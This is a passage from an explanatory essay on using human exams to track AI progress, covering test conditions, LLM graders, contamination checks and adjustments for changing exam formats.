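The worst items to remove are those that a model failed to answer. *A Comparative Study of ChatGPT and BingAI* used three practice papers of 200 items each and excluded 78, 66 and 69 items from them. Most of the excluded items had images or tables, but 39 were excluded because at least one chatbot gave no answer. On the first paper, BingAI got 99 of the remaining 122 items right, or 81%. If the 14 items it didn't answer were counted as wrong, its score would fall to 73%. If newer models refuse less often, excluding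 refusals hides part of their improvement.

### Keeping the conditions the same

Researchers have to set and record the rules when they give an exam to a model, because there is no exam room to impose the same rules on every candidate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) tested how much several of these rules matter. They prepared all 46 mathematics questions from the CSAT, South Korea's university entrance exam, within two hours of their release in November 2025, then gave them to 24 models.

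| Condition | What to record | How a change can affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Exact wording and language | Three styles of prompt moved a model's score by at most 1.6 points (Godoy). GPT-5 scored 95.7 with Korean instructions and 100 with English ones (Pyeon and colleagues). |
| Form of the question | Typed text, page image or PDF | Page images lowered the scores of Claude models and raised those of Gemini models (Pyeon and colleagues). |
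| Reasoning effort | The setting and the amount of text generated | Raising it took GPT-5 from 82.6 to 100 (Pyeon and colleagues). |
| Tools and web access | Search, code and reference books | Passages from the official curriculum improved CFA scores, especially on complex cases (Yao and colleagues). |
| Time | Limit, and what happens to late answers | One Qwen model lost about 24 points when answers from its last nine minutes didn't count (Pyeon and colleagues). |

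Prompt wording seems to matter less than people often assume, at least for multiple-choice questions. Reasoning effort, which controls how much working a model produces before it answers, matters much more. The highest setting used four to five times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as more typical settings.

Reasoning effort also can't be held fixed over a long series, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no such setting. Running every model at its highest setting measures the best result anyone could get from AI at the time, while limiting every model to the same cost per question measures something closer to value for money. Both are reasonable, but a series that switches from default to highest settings partway through will show a jump caused mostly by the switch.

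Web search should be off for any exam paper that is already online, because the model may find the answer key. The exam would then test its ability to look things up instead of its knowledge. Calculators and programming tools are easier to defend, since people use them at work, but scores obtained with them should be reported separately from scores without tools.

Allowing extra attempts can greatly raise a model's score. If a model has a 60% chance of answering an item correctly on each of three independent attempts, and one correct answer is enough, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. Under the same rule, guessing at random among four options would succeed 57.8% of the time. Repeated runs are still useful for showing how much scores vary by chance, as long as the researcher reports the average score rather than the best.

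The handling of unclear answers sometimes gives a model extra attempts. In *Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4*, a test on Taiwan's plastic surgery exam, assistants entered a question again whenever the model chose several options for a single-choice item, or only one where several were correct. The model therefore got another chance if it chose the wrong number of options, but not if it chose the wrong single option. *Trialling a Large Language Model (ChatGPT) in General Practice* used a fairer rule. The researchers retried a question up to three times if the model gave no definite answer, and recorded a blank if it still gave none.

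Software that extracts the answers can introduce errors. Pyeon and colleagues told each model to put its final answer in a box on the last line, and their program took the answer from the last box. A model that solves the problem but omits the box gets no marks. If older models omit it more often, strict extraction will exaggerate progress. The simplest check is to read the responses that the program couldn't interpret and report how many there were.

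The prompt should also fit the question type. Huang and colleagues asked every model for the "optimal answer" and told it to output only option letters, although 40 of their items had at least two correct options. The five models averaged 69% on those items, compared with 88.75% on single-choice ones. The items may have been harder, but the instruction probably contributed to the gap.

Human time limits don't suit models well. Korean candidates get 100 minutes for 30 questions, which Pyeon and colleagues scaled up to 152 minutes for all 46. Kimi K2 Thinking took 565 minutes, and they report that its score fell from 82.6 to 12.5 when late answers didn't count. The two scores may be on different scales, since 82.6% matches 38 of 46 items and 12.5% matches 19 of 152 marks, but the drop is large either way. Response time depends partly on how busy the provider's servers are and how many questions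 run at once. Unless the test is meant to measure speed, it is better to let models finish and record how long they took.

### The Korea Times test of November 2026

Jung's newspaper trial of the new CSAT papers, a year later, is a good example of a test that gives useful information about products without ranking the models behind them. It also included the free version of Perplexity, another AI tool:

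| Product | English reading (28 items) | Mathematics (46 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid | 28 | 46 |
| Perplexity, free | 27 | 44 |
| ChatGPT, free | 28 | 32 |

Jung set Claude's effort level to "High" and simply asked for the answers. The formulas in the PDF had turned into garbled text, so Claude converted the pages into images and read those. It also wrote Python code to check two probability questions by listing every possible combination. Perplexity left one question in each subject blank because it couldn't reliably read a chart and a graph. Of the questions it answered, it got only one wrong, in geometry.

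ChatGPT answered only two mathematics questions incorrectly, and the 12 it left unconfirmed account for the entire gap between its score and Perplexity's. So its mathematical ability could be anywhere from clearly worse than Perplexity's to about the same. Prompting it to answer every question, or typing the questions instead of supplying a PDF, might have settled this.

Jung reports that the test was not a controlled ranking. Claude was a paid product with a high effort setting, while the other two were free versions, and tool use also differed. The differences in score therefore reflect a mix of mathematical ability, file reading, effort and how readily each model commits to an answer. A fair ranking would need the same typed questions and images, the same tools, comparable effort and several runs of each model. Jung's test does show that a paying customer in November 2026 could upload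 these papers and receive correct answers to every question.

The same differences make it a mistake to treat the 2025 scores and these as a single trend. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 80 in Pyeon and colleagues' test, but it was a small, fast model working from typed text. Opus 5.5 is larger and had access to Python.

### Models that change or disappear

Even with good records, a researcher may be unable to repeat an old test, because companies withdraw models or update them under the same product name, sometimes without telling users. Zong and colleagues list two studies that gave GPT-3.5 the complete 2022 Chinese medical licensing exam. It scored 54% in one and 36.5% in the other. The study with the lower score didn't report when the test took place, how the researchers accessed the model, or what settings they used. The difference in scores could be due to a different model version, a different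 prompt or faulty marking, and it is probably too late to find out. Six of the 14 studies in the review gave no test date.

Dated version names solve part of this problem. Many companies let programmers request a particular version of a model through an API (a connection for software), while the version on the public website may change at any time. The record should include the full version name, the date and all settings. These details show what the researcher tested, but they don't keep the model available.

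Open-weight models are much safer in this respect because anyone can download and keep the weights, the numbers that make up the model. An archived model can still be tested on next year's exam, unlike a commercial model that has been withdrawn. Relying on someone else to host the model is still risky. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* replaced Llama 4 Maverick with an older Llama model after finding in April 2026 that its hosting service no longer offered Maverick in the form it needed. A host may also run a compressed version that gives slightly different answers, so the archive needs to include the software and the numerical precision as well as the weights.

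For commercial models, the best protection is to store every response in full. Pyeon and colleagues logged each request, response, extracted answer, time and error. If somebody later finds a mistake in the answer key or in the program that extracts answers, they can correct old scores without running the models again. Stored responses are also essential for exams with written answers, because the graders can change too.

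### Grading essays and worked solutions

Written answers need a grader. GAOKAO-Eval, a test of models on China's university entrance exam, used 54 experienced teachers. Repeating that every few months is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead.

In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used the written second phase of the São Paulo and Campinas exams from 2022 to 2025. They collected 919 subquestions and left out 39 whose official answers included images. Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model, turned each official answer into a list of points that a response either makes or doesn't. It then checked the responses of 21 models against the lists. A response that makes m of k points scores 10 × m/k. For example, if a question about muscle contraction has three points, a response that identifies the energy source and the proteins but leaves out the mechanism scores 6.67.

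This method gives partial credit consistently, but it treats every point as equally important. Scores ranged from 4.18 for a small Llama model to 9.10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To check the judge, two people graded a sample containing 200 of these yes-or-no decisions. They agreed with each other on 94.5%, while Sabiá-4 agreed with one of them on 89.5% and with the other on 87%. These percentages look better than they are, because graders who mostly say yes will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

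κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 between the two people, and 0.69 and 0.64 between Sabiá-4 and each of them. Sabiá-4 was a decent judge but clearly less reliable than a second person.

It mostly erred by giving credit for points that the human graders thought were missing. Weak responses miss more points, so they can gain more from this leniency, which will tend to make the gap between old and new models look smaller than it is. Sabiá-4 was also one of the 21 models it graded. Santos and colleagues found no sign that it favoured any family of models, but they had checked only 55 responses, too few to rule out a modest bias.

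When tracking a trend, it is more important for the judge to be consistent than perfect. If a stricter or more lenient judge takes over, every new score will shift, and the chart will show a change in AI ability that didn't happen. Human graders can cause the same problem. Cram-school instructors graded GPT-5.2's University of Tokyo answers, and a different team might be harsher next year.

Regrading old answers shows how far the grading has drifted. Each year, the researcher takes a sample of stored responses, removes the names and dates, mixes them with the new ones and gives them all to the current grader. Suppose last year's grader gave 100 old responses an average of 7.2 out of 10, and this year's grader gives them 7.6. If the newest model scores 8.3 and its predecessor scored 7.5 last year, half of the 0.8-point rise comes from the change of grader.

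A sample of 100 responses is enough to detect a 0.4-point shift. If the differences between old and new grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the average difference is 1.5/√100, or 0.15. The sample should include both weak and strong responses, because a new grader may be more generous to one kind than the other, in which case subtracting 0.4 from every score would be wrong.

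With an automatic judge, a sample is often unnecessary. Santos and colleagues spent about $83 grading all 21 models, so a researcher who changes judges can afford to regrade the whole archive. The lists of points should stay the same, because changing them can affect the scores as much as changing the judge. It also helps to choose an open-weight judge and keep a copy, since a commercial one may be withdrawn.

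## Keeping leaked questions from passing for progress

A researcher who runs each model only once must either reuse one old paper, which may be in newer models' training data, or switch to the newest paper each time, even though papers vary in difficulty. Running each model on several papers helps with both problems but costs more.

### Three ways to match models to papers

Suppose models A, B and C finish training in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each shortly before that year's exam paper comes out. On the log-odds scale, each model is 0.4 better than the last, and each paper is 0.2 easier than the last. A model trained on a paper gains an extra 0.5 on it.

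If all three models sit the 2023 paper, they get these scores:

| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (2023) | 60% | – | – |
| Model B (2024) | 79% (seen) | – | – |
| Model C (2025) | 85% (seen) | – | – |

Easier questions can't explain the 25-point rise, because the questions are the same. But B and C were trained on the exam paper, and the grid doesn't show how much that raised their scores. This design takes little work and works well when the paper is newer than every model, but the next model to come out may have been trained on the paper.

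If each model sits only the newest paper, the grid has a diagonal:

| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (2023) | 60% | – | – |
| Model B (2024) | – | 73% | – |
| Model C (2025) | – | – | 83% |

Leaked questions no longer contribute to the 23-point rise, but it still reflects both better models and easier exams. In log-odds, easier exams account for 0.4 of the 1.2 rise. This design is also cheap to run, and it doesn't require old models to stay available. However, the scores are hard to compare until somebody adjusts for difficulty, using either human results or models tested on both exams.

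The most expensive design has every model sit every paper:

| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (2023) | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| Model B (2024) | 79% (seen) | 73% | 77% |
| Model C (2025) | 85% (seen) | 87% (seen) | 83% |

The last column is the most useful because none of the models had seen the 2025 exam paper. The true improvement is the rise in score on that paper, from 69% to 83%, or 0.8 in log-odds. Both of the easier designs overestimated it by at least 50%.

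The full grid can also measure the leak. Model A had seen neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 one and did better on the 2025 paper, so that paper is probably easier. Model C did worse on it. In log-odds, A gained 0.2 and C lost 0.3, so if an easier paper helps every model equally, having seen the 2024 paper raised C's result on it by 0.5. But if each paper has 200 items, the 8-point difference between the two models' score changes has a standard error of about 6 points, so a real study would need more models or longer papers.

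Running all ten models on all ten papers takes 100 sittings instead of 10, and some of the old models will no longer be available.

Which cells count as unseen depends on each model's dates. *Seirênes* (2026), a study of a method for training models to reason, gives an example from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that helps select the US olympiad team. The February 2025 contest was unseen for a Qwen model released in September 2024, but not for the Qwen models released in August 2025. The 2026 contest was unseen for all of them. The release date is a safer guide than the training cutoff, the developer's stated end date for the training data, because a developer may add newer material in a later stage of training.

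### How exam questions get into training data

The simplest kind of leak is an exact copy. Exam bodies publish papers with their answer keys, other websites repost them, and AI developers collect text from the web on a huge scale. Near copies, such as translations, versions with different names and numbers, and questions that candidates wrote down from memory, are also common. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), in which the top models scored over 97% on mock papers for the first level of the financial analysts' exam, warns that paraphrased reconstructions or discussions of the questions may be in public training data. Worked solutions on forums could help a model even more than the questions, because they explain how to get the answer.

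Some developers also train on past exams deliberately. The training problems for *Seirênes* came partly from collections that draw on old AIME contests, so its 2024 AIME test questions may overlap with its training problems.

Even a new exam may contain old questions. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe a project that runs models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. The researchers searched the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems, mostly on question-and-answer sites, and of 1 of the 30 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Most of these problems were easy, and the researchers concluded that the overlap didn't affect the overall results.

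Human candidates also practise on past papers, and this is generally accepted. A model can likewise learn some contract law from old bar questions, which is more useful than memorising that the answer to question 14 is C. There is no sharp line between learning and memorising. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told VentureBeat in 2023 that even when the exact test is missing from the training data, "there will be something very close to it". For tracking progress, the practical question is how much higher a model scores on questions it could have seen in training than on equally hard questions it couldn't have seen.

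### Searching for copies

A developer can check for leaked questions by searching its training data for the exam. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and treated the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called this method superficial in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), because it would miss a question with the names and numbers changed.

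Fifty characters without spaces is about ten English words. If a copy has one different word in every ten, the search will usually find nothing, although any reader would recognise the question. It can also miss partial copies. If a forum post reproduces half of a long question word for word, each random string has roughly an even chance of missing the copied half, and all three will miss it about one time in eight. If the post reproduces only a fifth, all three will miss it about half the time. The search can also wrongly flag a question that shares only a stock instruction with unrelated text.

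Narayanan and Kapoor suggested using embeddings to compare the meanings of texts. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers. This can catch paraphrases, but they acknowledged that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar. A strict threshold would throw out most exam questions, since questions on the same subject resemble each other.

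Removing suspicious questions can leave almost nothing of an old paper. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) filtered 135 AIME problems for contamination:

| AIME contest | Problems before filtering | Problems after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 2 |
| 2023 | 30 | 4 |
| 2024 | 30 | 30 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 |
| 2026 (first paper only) | 15 | 14 |

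Two problems are too few to give a meaningful score for 2022. The filter kept all 30 problems from 2024, but that doesn't show that they hadn't leaked. One model in the study scored 67.9% on them and 52.5% on the 2025 problems. The 2024 contest may have been easier, or the filter may have missed a leak.

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they search the web for the test questions instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this for a multiple-choice benchmark and reported contamination rates of 66.7% in philosophy, 44.4% in professional accounting and 22.2% in moral disputes. All three percentages are multiples of one ninth, so the samples may have been as small as nine questions each. Finding a question online also doesn't establish that a model trained on it or remembered it, only that it was available.

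### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorized a question written after its training ended. If it does much better on questions from just before that date than on questions from just after, memorization is a likely reason.

The best-known example comes from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Narayanan and Kapoor reported Horace He's finding that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If the two sets had been equally hard for GPT-4, the chance that all ten solved problems would come from the older set would have been 1 in 184,756. The newer problems could have been harder, so Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 themselves on problems from 2021. Its training data ended that September. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, and problems are unlikely to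 have become that much harder within a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor also gave GPT-4 just the title of a problem, and it produced a link to the problem's contest. It had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised material about these problems, but it doesn't show that the scores in OpenAI's report were wrong. OpenAI had used recent problems for its Codeforces test, and GPT-4 did very badly on them. For most of the other exams in the report, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no clean way to divide the questions by date, so they couldn't measure how much GPT-4 had gained from leaks.

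School and professional exams usually have only one or two papers a year, and a difference in difficulty between papers can look like a leak. Balunovic and colleagues used human results to correct for this. They took a model's score on the 2025 AIME, found where it would place among human candidates, and looked up what candidates in the same position had scored in 2024. A model that had seen neither paper should get roughly that score on the 2024 paper.

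Many models beat their expected scores on the 2024 AIME, often by 10% to 20%. If these are percentage points, that is three to six problems out of 30. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model, beat its expected score by about 40%. On HMMT, a less prominent contest, the gap between the two years was much smaller.

A general gap like this could arise without leaks. All the models took the same two exams, and the 2025 problems might have been unusually hard for machines compared with people. With only 30 problems a year, a few such problems would be enough to cause the gap. But that can't easily explain why QwQ-Preview-32B had a much larger gap than other models. The small gap on HMMT also points to leaks, since we would expect a smaller gap if fewer people had copied and discussed the questions.

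Leaked questions inflated scores by a large amount, but real progress was much larger. OpenAI released both GPT-4o and o1, its first reasoning model, before the February 2025 contests, so neither model had seen the problems. GPT-4o scored 11.7% on the AIME and 5.8% on HMMT, while o1 scored 81.7% and 48.3%, gains of 70 and 42.5 points. Leaks matter more when comparing models only 10 points apart or measuring exactly how fast scores have risen.

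Other comparisons have found no drop after the cutoff. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 59.3% on questions from material published before its cutoff and 77.8% on questions from later material. This is weak evidence against leaks, because the second score comes from only three questions. Claude Opus 4.6 also improved, from 59.6% on the earlier material to 76.5% on the later material, but *ORQA* treats the whole comparison as a rough check because so few questions came from material published after the latest models' cutoffs.

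Larger samples don't solve every problem with this method. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics studies from a 26-month period. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. The researchers then removed important terms from the summaries of some of the same studies and asked models to fill in the blanks. On one set, three models did 3.5 to 5.3 points worse after the cutoff. On another, the drops were 0.7 to 2.3 points, which could be chance.

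The models had probably read many of the older studies. That helped them complete sentences from the studies, but not answer new questions about the same results. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which earlier researchers had reported a clear drop in scores after the cutoff. When a language model rewrote the problems without changing the solutions, the drop disappeared.

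A flat result is good evidence that leaks didn't raise the score on the questions as given, provided the sample is large and the difficulty is steady. It doesn't show that the source material was absent from training. If a researcher used a language model to rewrite old exam questions, a flat result on the rewritten questions may not hold for the original wording.

### Rewording the questions

If a model has memorised a question's wording, changing the wording should lower its score. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (Ul Haq and Cabot, 2026) tested 60 models on 1,171 questions from 30 sample exams for software testers. The exams are public, so the models may have trained on them. Only two models, an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reached the 65% pass mark on every exam. Those two then each answered 515 altered versions of questions they had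 got right.

GPT-5 answered 93.6% of the altered questions correctly, and Gemini 91.5%. They had scored 100% on the originals because of how Ul Haq and Cabot selected them, so the drops were 6.4 and 8.5 points. Each kind of change applied to about 86 questions, and some caused more errors than others:

| Change to the question | GPT-5 errors | Gemini errors |
|---|---|---|
| Some words replaced with synonyms | 3 | 8 |
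| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Options in a different order | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| All options replaced with irrelevant ones, plus "none of the above" | 12 | 8 |

These drops probably overstate the effect of leaks. A model may answer a question correctly by luck, and would get some of the same questions wrong on a second attempt even with the original wording. Ul Haq and Cabot ran GPT-5 three times on the original exams but report only its average scores, not how often its answer to a question changed between runs, so it is hard to subtract the effect of luck. The change that caused the most GPT-5 errors also altered the task, since choosing "none of the above" requires rejecting every other option instead of finding the best one.

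The results rule out that these two models simply memorized the exact wording of most answers, but the models may still have memorized the underlying facts or worked solutions. A model that had done so could still answer correctly after a change like the one in an altered question that replaced "statements" with "claims". The other 58 models didn't take the altered questions, so the study can't show whether newer models gained more from leaks than older ones, which is what matters for a trend.

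More drastic changes to the questions cause larger drops in scores, but these are even harder to interpret. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) turned some multiple-choice questions into open ones. In others, it replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct" or required the model to find every true statement. The best model's score fell by 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 points on the Polish ones, yet the study found little evidence of contamination. The new formats were harder, partly because they made it difficult to guess or to eliminate wrong options, so attributing the whole drop to leaked questions would be a serious mistake.

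The same problem affects *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, which found that rewording questions lowered scores by 19.8 points in law and ethics, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history. It argues that the subjects with the largest drops were also among the most contaminated. But its web search found copies of only 12.7% of the questions in the professional category, which includes law. If law had the same rate, getting all of those questions wrong after rewording would lower the score by at most 12.7 points. So either the search missed many copies, law was more contaminated than the rest of its category, or rewording made some of the questions harder.

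Researchers can separate the effect of memory from the effect of rewording itself by also rewording new questions that the model can't have seen. If rewording lowers a model's score by 8 points on an old exam and 6 on a new one, memory of the old wording probably accounts for only about 2 points. This doubles the work, and someone who knows the subject has to check that every reworded question still has the same answer.

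### Removing what the answer depends on

Another check is to hide something a candidate needs. A model that can answer a reading question without the passage must be using something else. On 17 November 2026 a reporter for the South Korean newspaper Herald Business photographed one page of the previous year's CSAT entrance exam and gave it to Claude Opus 5.5 without web search. The page had four literature questions, but the two poems and the old prose text they asked about were on an earlier page. Claude got all four right (장 2026, *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다*).

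With five options per question, random guessing would get all four right once in 625 attempts. But a model without the passage can do better than random guessing in several ways.

The exam was a year old, and 장 notes that it may have been in the training data, so Claude may have memorized it. Claude may also have learned about the literary works, which predate the exam. A well-read student could use the same knowledge, so it would be odd to call that cheating.

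Claude's explanations also relied on clues in the answer options. Claude rejected an option that said the persimmons in a poem were fully ripe because an option in another question mentioned deep green persimmons. For a question about what makes good writing, it compared the options with a short explanatory box still on the page. It called that answer practically a guess and marked three of its four answers as low confidence.

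The clues probably explain much of the result. They were real, and a model that clearly remembered the answer key would have less reason to be unsure. If the clues had narrowed each question to two options, guessing would get all four right about 6% of the time, which isn't remarkable. But a model's explanation isn't always a reliable account of how it reached an answer, and this one might have recognised the works or the questions without mentioning it. Four questions are too few to tell whether it did.

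Models can often answer correctly without seeing the full question, even when leaks are unlikely to be the main reason. Lasik and colleagues cite work by Balepur and others in which models that saw only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases. Aristo, a system built to answer school science questions, also scored above chance from the options alone.

A better version of the newspaper's test would use many more questions and ask them one at a time, so that one question couldn't reveal the answer to another. It would also include an exam released after the model, with the passages removed in the same way. If the model did equally well on both exams, memory of the old exam would be unlikely to explain its score. Using passages written specially for the new exam would also remove any advantage from knowing famous literature.

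Researchers can also ask the model to supply a missing part of the question instead of the answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* uses a test of this kind, which works on commercial models because it doesn't require access to their training data. Reproducing the exact wording of a wrong option by reasoning is much harder than choosing the right one, so it is better evidence that the model memorized the question. Failing the test doesn't rule out a leak, because a model may have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

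### New papers and private papers

These checks all look for leaks that may already have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the only ways to be sure of preventing leaks are to write a new exam for each test or to keep the questions entirely private. They also note that Microsoft and OpenAI made memorisation less likely by testing GPT-4 on paywalled medical questions.

Outsiders can't check results from private questions, and Balunovic and colleagues point out that the owners may give some organisations access and not others. Writing good questions is also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. Questions are also hard to keep private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that makes it and trusting the company not to train on them.

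The MathArena team tests models on new questions, but it has had to change where it gets them. In 2025 it ran models within hours or days of each contest and flagged any model released after the contest as possibly contaminated. By 2026 the contests had become too easy for the best models, and old ones were spreading online. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the project has retired all its contests for these reasons. It now uses a language model to write questions from newly published mathematics studies, and a person checks each question. The project adds a new edition of its main set every month and drops each edition after three months.

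They report that models almost always score about the same on editions from before and after their release. This suggests that leaks aren't inflating the results much, although Zhang and colleagues' work suggests that questions of this type might show no drop even if a model had trained on the original studies. Each edition costs about $100 in model use and takes a day of human review, but the team still had to skip July 2026 for lack of money. The new questions also have no human results, so changes in their difficulty can't be tracked as they could be with contest scores.

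The body that runs an existing exam series writes the new questions, so researchers don't have to. The best routine is to run every model that is still available on each new paper within days of its release, and to mark the stored responses once the answer key is final. This adds one column of uncontaminated results to the grid each year, but it requires rerunning old models every time. Archived open-weight models are especially useful because they can't have been trained on anything released after the researcher saved them.

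## Adjusting for changes in what the exam covers

Giving every model the newest paper limits leaks, but the scores track progress only if the papers test similar material. Exam bodies revise their exams for reasons unrelated to AI, and a long-running exam can come to have little in common with its early papers. In 1913, the Cambridge certificate now called C2 Proficiency was a 12-hour English exam with translation, dictation and phonetic transcription, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *110 years of Cambridge English exams* (2023).

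Over a shorter series of exams, an exam body may change how much weight each subject gets, for example by asking more about ethics and less about anatomy. It may change the question types, replacing essays with multiple choice or adding items that need a calculation or an image. The syllabus may gain or lose a topic. The law or medical guidance behind it may also change, which can make a previously correct answer wrong. The exam may also get shorter or move from paper to computer.

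Changes in an exam's length or delivery usually matter least for models. A shorter exam gives a less precise score, but whether candidates used pencils or laptops makes no difference to a model working from typed text. Adaptive testing is an exception because the computer gives harder questions to candidates who are doing well, so two exam-takers can get the same share of questions right on papers of different difficulty.

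### The law school test without its logic games

Some changes barely affect people's scores but greatly affect a model's. Until June 2024, the LSAT, the US law school admission test, had three scored sections: reading comprehension, logical reasoning (judging arguments in ordinary language) and analytical reasoning (logic games). In a logic game, test takers use a set of rules, such as which cookbooks a publisher can release in the same season, to work out what could or must be true.

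The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, removed the logic games because of a 2019 settlement with two blind people, according to its *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT*. The two had argued that the section disadvantaged them because they couldn't draw diagrams. A second logical reasoning section replaced the games from August 2024. LSAC analysed over 200,000 test sessions and found that the change would have "virtually no impact" on overall scores, according to its *Changes are coming to the LSAT in August 2024*.

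It would have had a large impact on GPT-4's. *AGIEval* (2023), a collection of questions from human exams, gives separate scores for the three sections. The last two rows below combine them, counting each section equally:

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic games | 24.4% | 35.2% |
| Logical reasoning | 52.6% | 80.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| Old LSAT (one section of each) | 47.5% | 67.2% |
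| New LSAT (two of logical reasoning, one of reading) | 56.9% | 82.4% |

The new format adds 15 points to GPT-4's score and 9 to ChatGPT's, without any change in either model. It also widens the gap between them from 20 points to 25, so subtracting the same amount from every model's score wouldn't undo the effect. People's scores hardly moved, presumably because candidates who are good at logic games tend to be good at the other sections too. GPT-4, by contrast, was much weaker at the games than at the other sections, and its low score on them wasn't due to chance. In *Lost in the Logic*, Malik (2024) tested it on 413 logic-game questions and it got only 33% right, when guessing among five options would get 20%.

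Newer models have nearly mastered the new format. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT of April 2025, and one of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, got all 77 questions right. Ku sets this result beside the scaled score of 163 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but GPT-4 had to play logic games and Kimi didn't. In raw scores, going from 67% on the old mix to 100% on the new one looks like a rise of 33 points. On the new mix alone it is about 18. (The questions came from different papers, so these figures are rough.)

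This break is easy to adjust for because the other two sections are still on the exam. LSAC's *Redesigned Official LSAT PrepTests Available Now* confirms that their content isn't changing, and LSAC has rearranged 58 full practice tests into the new format. A researcher can therefore leave the logic games out of the older exams and plot one trend line for the whole period. That line would omit any progress on logic games, where GPT-4 had the most room to improve. A researcher could track that progress separately with the old games, although newer models may have trained on them.

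### Reweighting to one blueprint

When only the mix of questions has changed, the researcher can calculate every year's score as if all the exams had the same mix. Suppose a model gets 90% of recall questions and 60% of calculation questions right in both 2024 and 2025. The 2024 exam is half recall and half calculation, while the 2025 exam is 70% recall and 30% calculation.

| | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
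|---|---|---|
| Score on the paper as set | 75% | 81% |
| Score with 50/50 weights | 75% | 75% |
| Score with 70/30 weights | 81% | 81% |

The raw score rises by 6 points, but the model is no better at anything. Applying either set of weights to both years removes the increase. Raw scores would also rise without any improvement in the model if an exam body cut back on image items, which tend to be harder for models.

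In general, the reweighted score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where p is the share of items the model got right in each of the k topics, and w is the topic's weight. The weights add up to 1. The values of p come from each year's own paper, but the weights come from one blueprint and stay the same in every year.

The choice of blueprint matters when models improve faster in some topics than in others. Suppose one model scores 90% on recall and 60% on calculation, and the next scores 92% and 90%. The gain is 16 points if recall and calculation are weighted 50/50, but only 10.4 if they are weighted 70/30. Both figures are correct, since they measure progress on different mixes of work. The newest blueprint is usually the better choice because it reflects what the profession tests now. Researchers should choose a blueprint before they see the scores, and ideally report the result under the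 other one too.

Reweighting requires a topic label for each item, which some exam bodies publish. If the exam body doesn't, the same person, or the same language model with the same instructions, should label the items from all years together. If one labeler puts a drug-dose problem under pharmacology and another puts it under calculation, the reweighted scores can shift because of the labeling alone.

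The categories also need to separate questions by format, because models can score very differently on the same subject when the format changes. *From Small to Large* gave models the same medical questions with and without the answer choices, and their mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. At those rates, converting a fifth of a multiple-choice exam to short-answer questions would lower the average model's score by about 6 points, even if the mix of subjects stayed the same. Part of the drop comes from questions that have several good answers once the choices are removed. For example, one question asked for a tool used in gene editing, and the answer key said CRISPR, but other tools are also used.

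Each category needs enough items, because reweighting magnifies the luck in small ones. The standard error of a reweighted score is

√(w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …)

where n is the number of items in each topic. If the 2025 paper has 200 items, 60 of them are calculations, and the score reweighted to 50/50 has a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 before reweighting. If only 10 of the 200 were calculations, the standard error would be 7.8 points, too much for a useful trend line.

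A topic that is missing from one of the papers can't be reweighted because it has no score, but the researcher can still work out the range the overall score must fall in. If a new topic makes up 10% of the latest blueprint, and an old model averages 80% on everything else, its score on the full blueprint must be between 72% and 82%. Reweighting also can't correct for harder questions within the same topics. That correction requires evidence from human results.

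### When to break the line

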